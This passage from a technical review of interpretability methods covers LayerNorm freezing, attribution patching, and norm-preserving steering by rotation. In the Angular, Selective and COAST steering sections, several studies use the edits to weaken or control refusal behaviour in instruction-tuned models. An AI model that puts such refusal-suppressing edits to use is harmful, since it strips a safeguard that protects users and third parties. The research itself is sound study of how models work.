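Gong and colleagues therefore tested the effect of freezing on their method for finding backups. The method ablates each head with and without the name movers in place, and ranks the heads by how much more this affects the output when the name movers are absent. They scored the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. Their method scored 0.941, while the best standard method that uses only the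 intact model scored 0.665.

They then recorded the denominators of every LayerNorm in the intact model and reused them in the ablated runs. Without an ablation, the replay matched the original logits to within 0.001. With frozen denominators the AUC rose to 0.983, and freezing the mean as well gave 0.978. The backup heads kept 81 per cent of their growth, which fell from 0.076 to 0.062. The average for the other heads fell from about zero to −0.030. Rescaling therefore accounted for about a fifth of the backups' growth but did not create the signal. It also inflated the scores of unrelated heads, so removing it made the backups stand out more clearly.

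A separate intervention supports the same conclusion. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the outputs of the eight backup heads at their original values, and the lead of "Mary" fell by a further 0.57. The backups must therefore be writing something different after the removal, not just receiving a larger multiplier. This evidence comes from one well-studied circuit in a small model, so it doesn't show how much self-repair elsewhere would remain after freezing.

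### When the denominator does part of the work

Freezing the denominator hides the effect of components that act mainly by changing it. The clearest examples are the confidence neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2. They have large output weights, but they shift all the logits by about the same amount, which leaves the probabilities nearly unchanged. They also increase the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization layer divides everything by a larger number. This moves the logits closer together and makes the model less certain. Freezing the denominator removes this second effect, so a confidence neuron would appear to do almost nothing.

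Baroni and colleagues tested this by replacing the changing denominator in GPT-2's LayerNorm with a constant, its average over many tokens. Doing this everywhere at once breaks the model, so they replaced it one layer at a time, training the model briefly after each change. The resulting models predicted held-out web text only slightly worse than control models that had the same extra training and kept their LayerNorm. The prediction error was 3.08 against 3.01 for GPT-2 Small, and 2.51 against 2.48 for GPT-2 XL.

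In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing any of the three strongest confidence neurons with its average output increased the prediction error. Doing so made no difference in the version without LayerNorm. The effect was much weaker in the control model, so the extra training explains part of the decline, but only removing LayerNorm eliminated it. The models without LayerNorm were also markedly overconfident, though Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of these neurons' effect fully explains this.

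Removing LayerNorm also changed the first token's norm. In the GPT-2 Medium models with LayerNorm, it jumped from about 500 to 3,600 at an early layer, while without LayerNorm it stayed between about 300 and 500. A constant denominator would pass such a spike to the next sublayer at full size. Training also penalized uneven norms, but the spike disappeared even in runs without that penalty.

Such spikes are a hard case for frozen denominators because they make up much of the norm. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, deleted them in two models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In these models, every third layer uses ordinary attention and the others use a variant that needs less computation. Before each ordinary attention layer, they set the four largest coordinates of the first token to zero. In one version the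 normalization layer computed a new denominator, and in the other it kept the value from just before the deletion while all later computation ran normally. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tasks that require finding facts in a text.

| Task | 340M: intact | Deleted | Deleted, frozen | 1.3B: intact | Deleted | Deleted, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 38.3 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 64.8 | 16.4 | 10.9 |
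| SWDE | 30.5 | 2.3 | 29.7 | 53.1 | 41.4 | 19.5 |
| SQuAD | 27.3 | 10.2 | 14.8 | 43.8 | 46.1 | 37.5 |
| NQ | 19.5 | 3.1 | 9.4 | 26.6 | 11.7 | 21.1 |
| Average | 28.9 | 4.5 | 15.2 | 47.1 | 28.9 | 22.3 |

Freezing the denominator raised the smaller model's average and lowered the larger model's, with most of the change in both coming from SWDE. Across the other three tasks, freezing doubled the smaller model's average from 5.2 to 10.4 per cent and lowered the larger model's by only 1.6 points. The benefit to the smaller model was therefore more consistent than the harm to the larger one, which improved on NQ.

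Recomputing the denominator after the deletion makes the first token's remaining coordinates much larger, and many later tokens attend to that position. Keeping the old denominator leaves those coordinates at their usual size, but the vector is then much shorter than any the attention layer received in training. Which version does more damage may well differ between models. Both left the average far below that of the intact model, whereas deleting four random coordinates barely affected it. The large coordinates therefore matter for more than their effect on the denominator.

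### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation it tests. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then computes the gradient of the output with respect to every activation in one backward pass. The estimated effect of a patch is the difference between the activation's values on the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient.

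This linear approximation can fail badly for a large patch to the whole stream, because normalization is nonlinear. Suppose the clean vector and the donor's vector have the same norm and are at right angles, with directions u and u*. After the patch, the normalized vector points along u*. The patch subtracts the old direction and adds the new one, but the Jacobian of normalization maps any change along the current vector to zero, so the subtraction has no effect on the estimate. The estimate is therefore u + u*, which still contains all of the old direction. If the researcher treats the denominator as a constant in the backward pass, the estimate is u*, which is correct.

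Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching for language models, had suggested freezing the denominator for this reason. Kramár and colleagues analysed when this helps, using a toy model with a single normalization layer, h/‖h‖. If the two vectors have equal norm and the cosine between them is q, the straight-line estimate has an error of 1 − q and the frozen estimate is exact. If the norms differ, the error of the frozen estimate equals the relative difference in norm, whatever the angle.

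The next table compares the two in three cases. The clean vector is (1, 0), so the first coordinate is parallel to it and the second is perpendicular. The middle row shows the earlier example of ablating a component of length 60 from a stream of norm 100.

| Vector after the patch | Correct result | Straight-line estimate | Error | Frozen estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.00 | (0, 1) | 0 |
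| (0.64, 0.48) | (0.80, 0.60) | (1, 0.48) | 0.23 | (0.64, 0.48) | 0.20 |
| (1.1, 0.1) | (0.996, 0.091) | (1, 0.1) | 0.01 | (1.1, 0.1) | 0.10 |

In the last row the patch is small, and freezing makes the error ten times as large. Kramár and colleagues conclude that freezing will probably help with patches to the whole stream, where the vectors may have similar norms but point in very different directions, and will generally not help with patches to single heads or neurons, which change the stream only slightly. They did not test this in a trained model.

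Shrinking every component by the same small fraction only shortens the residual stream, and the final normalization layer undoes that. When the effect of deleting each component is estimated with the ordinary gradient, the estimates must therefore add up to zero. In the example where one component contributes 3 to the logit and everything else contributes 8, the estimates are a rise of 0.96 for deleting the first and a fall of 0.96 for deleting the rest. Deleting the first actually lowers the logit by 1, so its estimate has the wrong sign. With a frozen denominator, the estimates are −3 and −8, a total drop equal to the whole logit. They overstate the effect of deleting one component, but they correctly show that both support the answer.

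### Evidence for and against freezing in gradients

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) introduces GIM, a method that uses frozen denominators. It runs the model forward as usual but treats the denominator as a constant in the backward pass. GIM also changes how the backward pass handles the attention softmax and products of two activations. On a benchmark that scores how well a selected part of a model reproduces the behaviour of the whole, GIM averaged 2.13 across four tasks and four models, compared with 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching and 1.56 for a stronger version that averages gradients over several points.

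Those scores cover all three changes together. To separate them, Edin and colleagues left out one at a time in a related task, ranking the words of a prompt by importance, with five models and six datasets. They tested each ranking in two ways: by removing the top-ranked words and measuring how much the prediction worsened, and by keeping only those words and measuring how well the prediction was preserved. Leaving out the freeze made the ranking worse in 22 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset on the first test, and in 29 on the second. Most of the exceptions on the first test came from Qwen2.5-3B, where leaving out the freeze improved the result on five datasets and made no difference on the sixth. So freezing usually helps when combined with the other two changes, but not in every model.

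The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm provide evidence against the view that normalization is the main reason attribution patching is inaccurate. If it were, the method should work better in a model whose normalization denominators are constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small on 480 prompts of the "Mary and John" kind. They patched the whole residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to do poorly, and compared the estimates with real activation patching. Removing LayerNorm did not reduce the error. The average improvement over the control model was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers.

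They conclude that other non-linear parts of the transformer are probably responsible. Kramár and colleagues have evidence that the softmax that produces attention weights is one of them. When a head gives almost all its attention to one token, the softmax is nearly flat, so its gradient is close to zero even if a patch would redirect the head completely. In a test on Pythia-12B, recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it removed most of the important heads' missed effects.

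The similarity of the prompts may also have limited how much removing LayerNorm could help. The prompts in each pair differ only in the order of the names, so their two streams may point in similar directions at most positions. When the streams have equal norms and a cosine of 0.95, the straight-line error from one normalization layer is only 0.05. Measuring these cosines would show whether the experiment tested the large patches for which freezing should help.

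The results from GIM and from GPT-2 are compatible because the two teams measured success differently. Baroni and colleagues compared the gradient estimate with the effect of changing one activation while the rest of the model stayed in place. Edin and colleagues scored their rankings by removing many parts or words together. Removing a single component makes the others grow to compensate, so an accurate estimate of that patch has to include the growth. Removing many at once also removes much of what would have grown, so a component's own contribution may be the better guide to its importance.

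## Steering by rotation at constant norm

Adding a vector to the residual stream generally changes both its direction and its norm. Several steering methods keep the norm fixed and change only the direction. They differ in the plane of rotation, how they set the angle, and which tokens they edit.

### Adding and rescaling

The simplest method adds the steering vector as usual, then rescales the result to the old norm:

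h′ = r(h + αs)/‖h + αs‖

The next sublayer receives the same input with or without the rescaling. But the rescaling sets β, the factor by which the edit multiplies the norm, to 1, so later sublayers' outputs keep their usual weight in the stream.

Vu and Nguyen derive the result mentioned earlier, that this edit is a rotation of less than 180°. If θ is the angle between h and s, addition gives the vector these coordinates along s and across it:

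(r cos θ + α, r sin θ)

The old and new vectors both lie in the plane of h and s, so once they have the same norm, one is a rotation of the other. The table shows this for r = 10 and θ = 60°.

| α | After addition | After rescaling | Angle to s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | (20, 8.66) | (9.18, 3.97) | 23.4° |
| 5 | (10, 8.66) | (7.56, 6.55) | 40.9° |
| 0 | (5, 8.66) | (5, 8.66) | 60° |
| −5 | (0, 8.66) | (0, 10) | 90° |
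| −15 | (−10, 8.66) | (−7.56, 6.55) | 139.1° |

The second coordinate stays positive, so the vector never crosses the line through s. A positive α turns h by less than θ, and a negative α turns it by less than 180° − θ. Apart from its gain, RMSNorm does the same rescaling but to a different fixed length, so the same limits apply to ordinary addition followed by RMSNorm. Directional ablation is the case where the vector ends at exactly 90° to s.

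A true rotation could continue past s, but the extra range is of little use in this plane. Turning the example vector by 120° gives (5, −8.66), which has the same concept score as the original but reverses the sign of everything else in the vector.

The table also shows that the part across s shrinks from 8.66 to 3.97 at α = 15, even though the norm stays constant. Any rotation in the plane of h and s that lengthens the part along s shortens the part across it, because a vector of norm r with a concept score of γ has a part across s of length r√(1 − γ²).

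A researcher can also choose α separately for each token, so that every token reaches the same score γ. After rescaling, the result is

h′ = r(γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

where v is the unit vector across s in the plane of h and s. Aparin and Gaintseva point out that this is exactly Spherical Steering, a method described below, aimed at the same score. Without the rescaling, the two methods still produce the same direction and differ only in the norm.

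### Householder pseudo-rotation

Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, observed that activations within a layer have similar norms and concluded that a good edit must keep them similar. At each layer it edits, their method trains a linear probe and a small network. The probe is a classifier that separates activations on correct answers from activations on incorrect ones. Its weights define a flat boundary through the origin, with a unit vector n pointing to the correct side. The network predicts how far to turn each activation.

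The probe serves as the gate. If h is on the correct side, the method leaves it alone. Otherwise it first reflects h in the boundary:

h̃ = h − 2(n·h)n

This step, a Householder reflection, reverses the part of h along n and keeps the rest, so the norm does not change. The method then turns h by the predicted angle φ in the plane of h and h̃:

h′ = (sin φ/sin ω) h̃ + (sin(ω − φ)/sin ω) h

where ω is the angle between h and h̃. An angle of 0 returns h, and an angle of ω returns the reflection. For example, if n is (1, 0) and h is (−3, 4), the reflection is (3, 4) and ω is about 74°. A predicted angle of 90° goes slightly further, to (4, 3). All three vectors have a norm of 5.

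The difference between h̃ and h is a multiple of n, so the rotation takes place in the plane spanned by h and n. Adding some multiple of n and rescaling gives the same edit, unless the rotation goes past n. The method's contribution is a separate coefficient for each token, which the network learns from pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question. Its training target is the angle between the two activations, or zero if the activation already comes from a correct answer.

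Pham and Nguyen edited the five layers whose probes were most accurate and tested the models on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose from 29.6 to 51.8 per cent in Llama 2 7B Chat and from 36.4 to 52.3 per cent in Llama 3 8B Instruct. In Mistral 7B Instruct it rose only from 54.3 to 55.0 per cent, a gain well within the standard error of about 2.5 points.

When they used the reflection alone, without the predicted angle, accuracy stayed within half a point of the unsteered model's in all three cases. A reflection also keeps the norm constant, so the full method's gains must have come from how far it turned the activations. The reflection may turn them too little. For example, if the cosine between h and n is −0.05, the reflection moves h from 93° to 87° away from n, a turn of less than 6°.

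The side effects were small. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose on Wikipedia text from 13.71 to 13.72 in Llama 2 and from 11.95 to 11.96 in Llama 3. Pham and Nguyen compared this with inference-time intervention, which adds fixed vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads. In Llama 3, that method raised perplexity to 17 at its recommended coefficient of 15 and to more than 4,000 at 50.

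The gate could explain much of this difference. If the probe places most Wikipedia tokens on the correct side, the method hardly edits them. Rotating every token would show how much of the benefit comes from the constant norm.

### Angular Steering's fixed plane

The plane spanned by h and s is different for every token. Vu and Nguyen's Angular Steering instead uses one plane for all tokens and layers. They argue that a plane containing h may also contain other important features of the activation, and that recomputing the plane for every token takes a lot of computation.

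The first axis of their plane, b₁, is the steering direction. To find it, they compute a difference of means after each of the two normalization layers in every block, which gives 56 candidates in a 28-layer model. They choose the candidate with the highest average cosine similarity to the others. The second axis, b₂, comes from the first principal component of the candidates, which is roughly the direction along which the candidates vary most. They subtract the part of this component that lies along b₁ and rescale the rest to length 1.

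Write p₁ and p₂ for the coordinates of h along the two axes, ℓ = √(p₁² + p₂²) for the length of the part in the plane, and h_out for the part outside it. There are two ways to rotate. One turns every token by the same offset φ:

h′ = h_out + (p₁ cos φ − p₂ sin φ)b₁ + (p₁ sin φ + p₂ cos φ)b₂

The other moves every token to the same target angle ψ, measured from b₁:

h′ = h_out + ℓ(cos ψ b₁ + sin ψ b₂)

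Vu and Nguyen use the target formula in their experiments. Their adaptive version uses a gate to edit only tokens with a positive p₁. This suits attempts to weaken a behaviour, since tokens without that behaviour need no edit.

Neither formula changes h_out, so rotating in a fixed plane preserves the part of the activation outside that plane, which a constant norm alone would not guarantee. Rotation can still change other features that lie partly in the plane. The fixed plane also limits the edit. If the part in the plane has length 5 and the part outside has length 12, the norm is 13, and no angle can give a concept score above 5/13, or about 0.38. Addition can align the same vector with s as closely as the researcher likes, but only by making the part in the plane much larger than the part outside it.

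### Rotating the stream or the sublayer's copy

Unlike the methods above, Vu and Nguyen's Angular Steering rotates the normalized copy of the residual stream that each attention or MLP block reads, not the residual stream itself. A constant norm is useful in both places, but for different reasons.

Keeping r constant when editing the residual stream preserves the relative weight of what later sublayers add. The edit stays in the stream, so it can affect every later sublayer and the logits.

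Editing the normalized copy does not change the stream's norm, but the sublayer receives the edited vector at its full length because no further normalization comes before it. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, a normalized vector has a length of 48 before the gain. Adding a vector of length 40 at right angles to it would give the sublayer an input of length 62, about 30 per cent longer than usual, while a rotation keeps the length at 48. The growth of the stream's norm with depth also does not matter here, because the same angle turns the copy equally at every layer.

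The disadvantage is that the edit does not carry over to the next sublayer, which reads a fresh copy of the stream. Vu and Nguyen therefore have to repeat the rotation at every normalization layer before an attention or MLP block. The model computes the logits from the stream, which the edit changes only through the sublayers' outputs.

The gain stretches the sphere of normalized vectors into an ellipsoid, so rotating a vector after the gain can give the sublayer a highly unusual input even though the norm stays the same. Suppose a model has only two coordinates, with gains of 2 and 0.5. RMSNorm can then produce (2.83, 0), but nothing longer than 0.71 along the second axis. Rotating (2.83, 0) by 90° gives (0, 2.83), which is four times as long as any vector the sublayer normally receives in that direction. In a real model, rotating two directions among thousands should usually have a milder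 effect, and rotating before the gain would avoid the problem.

### Experiments with Angular Steering

Vu and Nguyen tested six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, mainly on refusal. They used the adaptive version and moved the target angle around the full circle in steps of 10°. The behaviour changed gradually, from strong in one part of the circle to weak in the opposite part, and the effect was smallest in Gemma. Emotions also changed gradually when they steered between sadness and happiness. A classifier's happiness score rose from 0° to 140°, stayed high until 180° and dropped between 290° and 310°.

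The effect depended on the choice of plane. Rotating in a plane spanned by two random directions had little or no effect in five of the six models. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, the behaviour changed erratically and the text was often incoherent.

Vu and Nguyen checked for side effects with tinyBenchmarks, a set of shortened tests with 100 questions each on subjects such as science, mathematics and general knowledge. Accuracy stayed close to that of the unsteered model at most angles. The main exception was again Qwen2.5-3B, which did worse on every test at angles between 160° and 280°. They suspect that another feature shares the plane in this model. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 70 per cent, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so each test could miss a small loss.

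Without the gate, the models with at least 7 billion parameters still wrote coherent text at every angle, but the two 3B models did not. Qwen2.5-3B often switched to Chinese, and Llama-3.2-3B answered English prompts with refusals in several languages. The rotation kept the norm constant, so a constant norm is not enough to keep a small model coherent.

Vu and Nguyen also compared their fixed plane with the plane spanned by h and s. They generated text at every angle and measured its perplexity under the unsteered model.

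| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane, mean | Fixed plane, highest | Plane of h and s, mean | Plane of h and s, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 8.8 | 17.2 | 3.7 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 9.4 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 35.1 |

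The highest values are two to fifteen times as large in the plane of h and s. Low values are harder to interpret because a model that keeps repeating a phrase also produces predictable text.

Benchmark accuracy under rotation in the plane of h and s fell at most angles and recovered near 90°. The geometry suggests why. Rotating to 90° removes only the part of h along s. Rotating to 0° or 180° removes the part of h not along s, and angles between 180° and 360° reverse that part's sign. Rotating through the full circle therefore makes much less sense in a plane that contains h than in a fixed plane, where h_out remains at every angle.

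In a separate test, Vu and Nguyen tuned addition and rotation in the plane of h and s. The two methods scored the same in all six models on one measure of the target behaviour and almost the same on the others, as one would expect if normalization turns addition into a rotation. The practical difference was that addition required tuning an unbounded coefficient for each layer, while rotation required tuning a single angle.

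### Spherical Steering

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate the stream itself, in the plane of h and s. For truthfulness, they compute s from the activations at the last token of correct and incorrect answers. Their method moves h a fraction t of the way towards s along the great circle, the shortest path between two points on a sphere:

h′ = r[(sin((1 − t)θ)/sin θ)(h/r) + (sin(tθ)/sin θ)s]

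Rotating by a fraction t shrinks the angle to s from θ to (1 − t)θ, so the new concept score is cos((1 − t)θ). Starting from c = 0, t = 0.5 leaves an angle of 45° and a score of 0.71. Adding s with α = r gives the same direction, but the vector is 41 per cent longer. Setting t = 1 gives rs, which keeps only the original activation's norm.

A gate chooses t for each token. It first computes

δ = −tanh(κc)

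which runs from −1 for tokens that point strongly along s to 1 for tokens that point strongly against it. If δ is above a threshold k, the gate sets

t = a(δ − k)/(1 − k)

and otherwise t is 0. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the maximum strength. The authors derive the gate from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which describes directions clustered around a mean. They also show that it amounts to a simple threshold on the cosine, because it opens when c is below −artanh(k)/κ. With κ = 20, a value they suggest, and k = 0.3, the gate opens just below c = −0.015.

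The next table uses these values and a = 0.8.

| c before the edit | t | γ after the edit | Size of everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 99% |
| −0.05 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 69% |
| −0.10 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 39% |

Small differences in c become very large, and their order reverses. The token that pointed most strongly away from s ends up closest to s, while a neutral token stays where it was. The last row also shows how much of a vector an edit can remove without changing its norm.

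On TruthfulQA, the method raised the average of three multiple-choice scores from 38 to 53 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 39 to 52 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. You et al. then varied the maximum strength a in base Llama-3.1-8B, rotating at layer 24. They measured how often the model chose the correct answer, and used two judge models to assess whether its written answers were truthful and informative. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

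| a | Correct choice | Truthful | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 27.1 | 37.9 | 95.8 | 36.2 |
| 0.5 | 33.9 | 59.2 | 91.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.7 | 41.6 | 86.1 | 42.8 | 36.9 |
| 1.0 | 46.2 | 96.9 | 11.7 | 11.4 |

At full strength, nearly all the answers were truthful, but few were informative. The prompt tells the model to answer "I have no comment" when it is unsure, and this would count as truthful. The norm was the same in every row, so excessive steering can ruin a model's answers even when only the direction changes. The researcher still has to tune the strength, although a fraction between 0 and 1 is easier to search than an unbounded coefficient.

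In another test, on written answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the product of the two scores fell sharply without the gate once a exceeded 0.6. With the gate and k at 0.3, the product remained stable up to full strength. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rotating at three layers instead of one raised the product from 52 to 74 per cent but hardly changed the share of correct choices. Both measures were worse with four or five layers than with three.

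You et al. justify keeping the norm constant by comparing activations on correct and incorrect answers. The average norms differed by less than 1 per cent at every layer, so they conclude that the direction must carry the information about truthfulness. This is a good reason to steer by changing the direction, but it does not show that changing the norm is harmful, which depends on how the later sublayers respond.

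Gates make it harder to compare steering methods fairly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used a gated rotation of this kind to compare several steering directions, matching the strength of the edits on neutral sentences. But for some directions the gate opened wider on the test material, so those directions received larger edits in the test. The paper warns that some of its rotation results therefore mix the effect of the gate with that of the rotation.

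Some later methods keep the norm constant but leave the plane of h and s. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) describes one called COAST. It fixes the concept score, then looks among all directions with that score for the one that disturbs other features least, which is not necessarily the one reached by the shortest turn towards s.

### Does Angular Steering change the norm?

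Dang and Ngo (2026) claim in *Selective Steering* that Angular Steering's target formula does not keep the norm constant. They blame this for the incoherent text that Angular Steering produces in small models. If they were right, Angular Steering would not belong in this section.

The target formula preserves the norm of every activation at every angle, because it leaves h_out alone and gives the in-plane part the length ℓ that it already had. For example, take an activation with coordinates (3, 4) in the plane and a part of length 12 outside it. Its norm is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13. With a target angle of 0°, the formula moves the in-plane part to (5, 0), and the norm is √(25 + 144) = 13. Their proof that the norm changes also sets the target angle to 0°. They expect the formula to leave h unchanged, as a rotation by 0° would, and show that it generally does not. They conclude from this that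 the norm has changed, but a vector can change direction without changing length.

The misunderstanding comes from the angle's two meanings. An angle of 0° means no rotation in the offset formula, but in the target formula it means that the in-plane part should point along b₁. The table applies each formula to three tokens.

| In-plane part before | Target angle of 0° | Offset of 90° |
|---|---|---|
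| (3, 4) | (5, 0) | (−4, 3) |
| (−4, 3) | (5, 0) | (−3, −4) |
| (0, −5) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |

The target formula makes the three tokens identical in the plane. If their in-plane lengths had differed, only that difference would remain there. An offset preserves all distances and angles between tokens, and the opposite offset would undo it. The target formula may well harm a model that uses the erased differences to tell tokens apart, which is a more plausible problem than a change in norm.

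But a fixed offset has a disadvantage too, because it changes the scores of opposite tokens in opposite directions. Suppose that tokens near 0° express happiness and tokens near 180° express sadness. A target angle of 0° moves every token towards happiness, while an offset of 180° makes the sad tokens happy and the happy ones sad. Dang and Ngo argue that, at the layers they select, rotation consistently moves activations towards one class of examples, which is true of a target angle but not of a fixed offset.

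The formulas also differ when the researcher edits the stream at several layers. Three offsets of 20° can add up to a turn of 60°, while repeating a target rotation only corrects what the sublayers have written in the plane since the last edit.

### Selective Steering's layer rule and results

Selective Steering, Dang and Ngo's own method, uses the offset formula in the same kind of fixed plane. It has no gate for individual tokens. Instead, it steers only at layers where

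(μ₊·s)(μ₋·s) < 0

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations on examples with and without the behaviour. The rule selects the layers where the two means fall on opposite sides of zero along the steering direction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the early layers barely separate the two classes, and the means take opposite signs in the middle layers.

Dang and Ngo compared the method with both versions of Angular Steering in eight instruction-tuned models, again with refusal as the test behaviour. The table gives the average accuracy on four tinyBenchmarks tests (science, mathematics, general knowledge and common sense) at the angle where each method steered most strongly. It also gives the share of 4-grams (four consecutive items of text) that were repeated, averaged over all angles. All figures are percentages, and "gated" is the adaptive version of Angular Steering.

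| Model | Accuracy, unsteered | Angular | Angular, gated | Selective | Repetition, Angular | Angular, gated | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42 | 10 | 40 | 41 | 22 | 14 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62 | 29 | 63 | 62 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71 | 53 | 70 | 71 | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62 | 8 | 59 | 60 | 46 | 41 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71 | 0 | 66 | 70 | 27 | 18 | 2 |
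| Qwen2.5-7B | 76 | 69 | 74 | 76 | 14 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58 | 0 | 22 | 59 | 82 | 42 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78 | 0 | 78 | 78 | 99 | 51 | 15 |

Selective Steering preserved accuracy in every model and reduced repetition in all but Llama-3.1-8B. Its perplexity stayed below 2.0, the paper's limit for stable text, at every angle. Both versions of Angular Steering exceeded that limit at many angles, especially in the smallest models.

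Model size does not fully explain the failures, because ungated Angular Steering also failed completely in Gemma-2-9B. Vu and Nguyen found coherent text at every angle in the same model without the gate, so the two teams' implementations or settings probably differ. The gated version's high accuracy may partly reflect how rarely the gate acts, since it edits only tokens whose activations point towards refusal, and ordinary benchmark questions may contain few of them. Selective Steering has no such gate, so its accuracy is better evidence that the edit itself does little harm.

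We can't tell from the experiments whether rotation is better than addition. In the main table on behaviour control, the rows for addition and ungated Angular Steering are identical to four decimal places on all four measures for all eight models. Two different edits would be unlikely to produce this by chance. Perhaps both rows came from the same outputs, or the code for the two methods performed the same edit.

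Dang and Ngo tested the layer rule separately in three models. They fixed the offset at the angle that worked best with their rule, then applied it to other sets of layers. Steering a random half of the layers or the first half had almost no effect on the behaviour, and steering the second half had an inconsistent effect. Steering every layer had a moderate effect, but when they read the outputs, they found the text incoherent and repetitive. The offset formula kept the norm exactly constant at all of these layers, so the incoherent text is further evidence that a constant norm does not guarantee coherence. The comparison somewhat favours the layer rule, because each alternative might have worked better at a different angle.

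The other ablation was meant to show that norm preservation is essential. It kept the selected layers but replaced the offset formula with Angular Steering's target formula, using the same number of degrees. The steering effect almost disappeared in all three models. Both formulas preserve the norm, so the norm can't be the reason. The number of degrees means something different in each formula. An offset of 100° rotates a token that starts at 53° to 153°, while a target of 100° rotates it to 100°. An angle tuned for one formula is therefore arbitrary for the other. A fair test would tune the angle separately for each formula at the same layers. Without that test, the evidence for choosing the layers carefully is stronger than the evidence for replacing the formula.

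## Does keeping the norm constant make steering more reliable?

The case for rotating activations instead of adding to them rests on two premises: that models encode concepts in an activation's direction and not its norm, and that an activation should keep its original norm. The second doesn't follow from the first. Even if the norm doesn't encode the concept, changing it alters the weight of everything that later sublayers write, which could help or harm the model.

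Aparin and Gaintseva tested both premises in the seven models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, whose norms they had measured. They used TruthfulQA for truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB for the sentiment of film reviews, and CivilComments for toxicity. For each model and dataset, they computed a difference of means from 256 contrasting pairs. They then steered the residual stream at every token position in one layer, three-quarters of the way through the model.

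The experiments measured the intended effect by the number of correct choices on TruthfulQA and the share of continuations that were positive or non-toxic. They measured damage by the perplexity ratio on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions. All of them used one random seed and two folds (two ways of splitting the data between finding the direction and testing it).

They compared six edits, all of which move h within the plane of h and s:

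| Edit | Same for every token | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | Coefficient α | Changes |
| Rescaled addition | Coefficient α | Kept |
| Fixed-angle rotation | Angle of the turn | Kept |
| Matched addition | Final score γ | Changes |
| Matched rotation | Final score γ | Kept |
| Scaled rotation | Final score γ | Multiplied by β |

Matched rotation is Spherical Steering with a chosen target score and no gate. For the three edits that do not fix γ, the researchers searched for the strength that gave the target score on average.

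### Concepts can be read from the direction alone

To test the first premise, Aparin and Gaintseva trained three linear probes on each model and dataset. One received the raw activation h, one the unit-length vector h/r, and one only the norm r. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Model | Raw | Normalized | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5 | 92.4 | 53.4 |
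| IMDB | Gemma-2-9B-it | 75.4 | 74.5 | 51.1 |
| CivilComments | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 83.9 | 84.5 | 47.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.6 | 81.1 | 53.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.1 | 70.1 | 57.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemma-2-9B-it | 57.6 | 58.4 | 51.7 |

Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, normalizing the activation changed the accuracy by at most 0.9 points. The norm-only probes scored between 45 and 58 per cent, close to guessing. Gemma is the hardest test because its norms vary so much between prompts that they could easily have carried information about the concept, but even there they did not.

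This result is unsurprising because every sublayer receives a normalized copy of the stream, so a concept stored only in the norm would not reach the next sublayer. But a linear probe on a single number can only apply a threshold, so it would miss a concept that made the norm either unusually large or unusually small. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that moving the activation along the same direction will change what the model writes. Still, the first premise holds up well for these four datasets.

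### Same direction, different norm

Matched addition and matched rotation give each token exactly the same direction, so any difference in their effects must come from the norm. The size of that difference follows from the formulas. Addition leaves the part of h across s at its old length, r√(1 − c²). After the edit, this part has to make up a fraction √(1 − γ²) of the new norm. The norm therefore grows by a factor of

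β = √((1 − c²)/(1 − γ²))

The table shows this factor for a token that starts at c = 0, and how much of everything else remains after normalization. That amount is the same for both edits.

| Target γ | Turn | Size of everything else | β under matched addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 99.5% | 1.005 |
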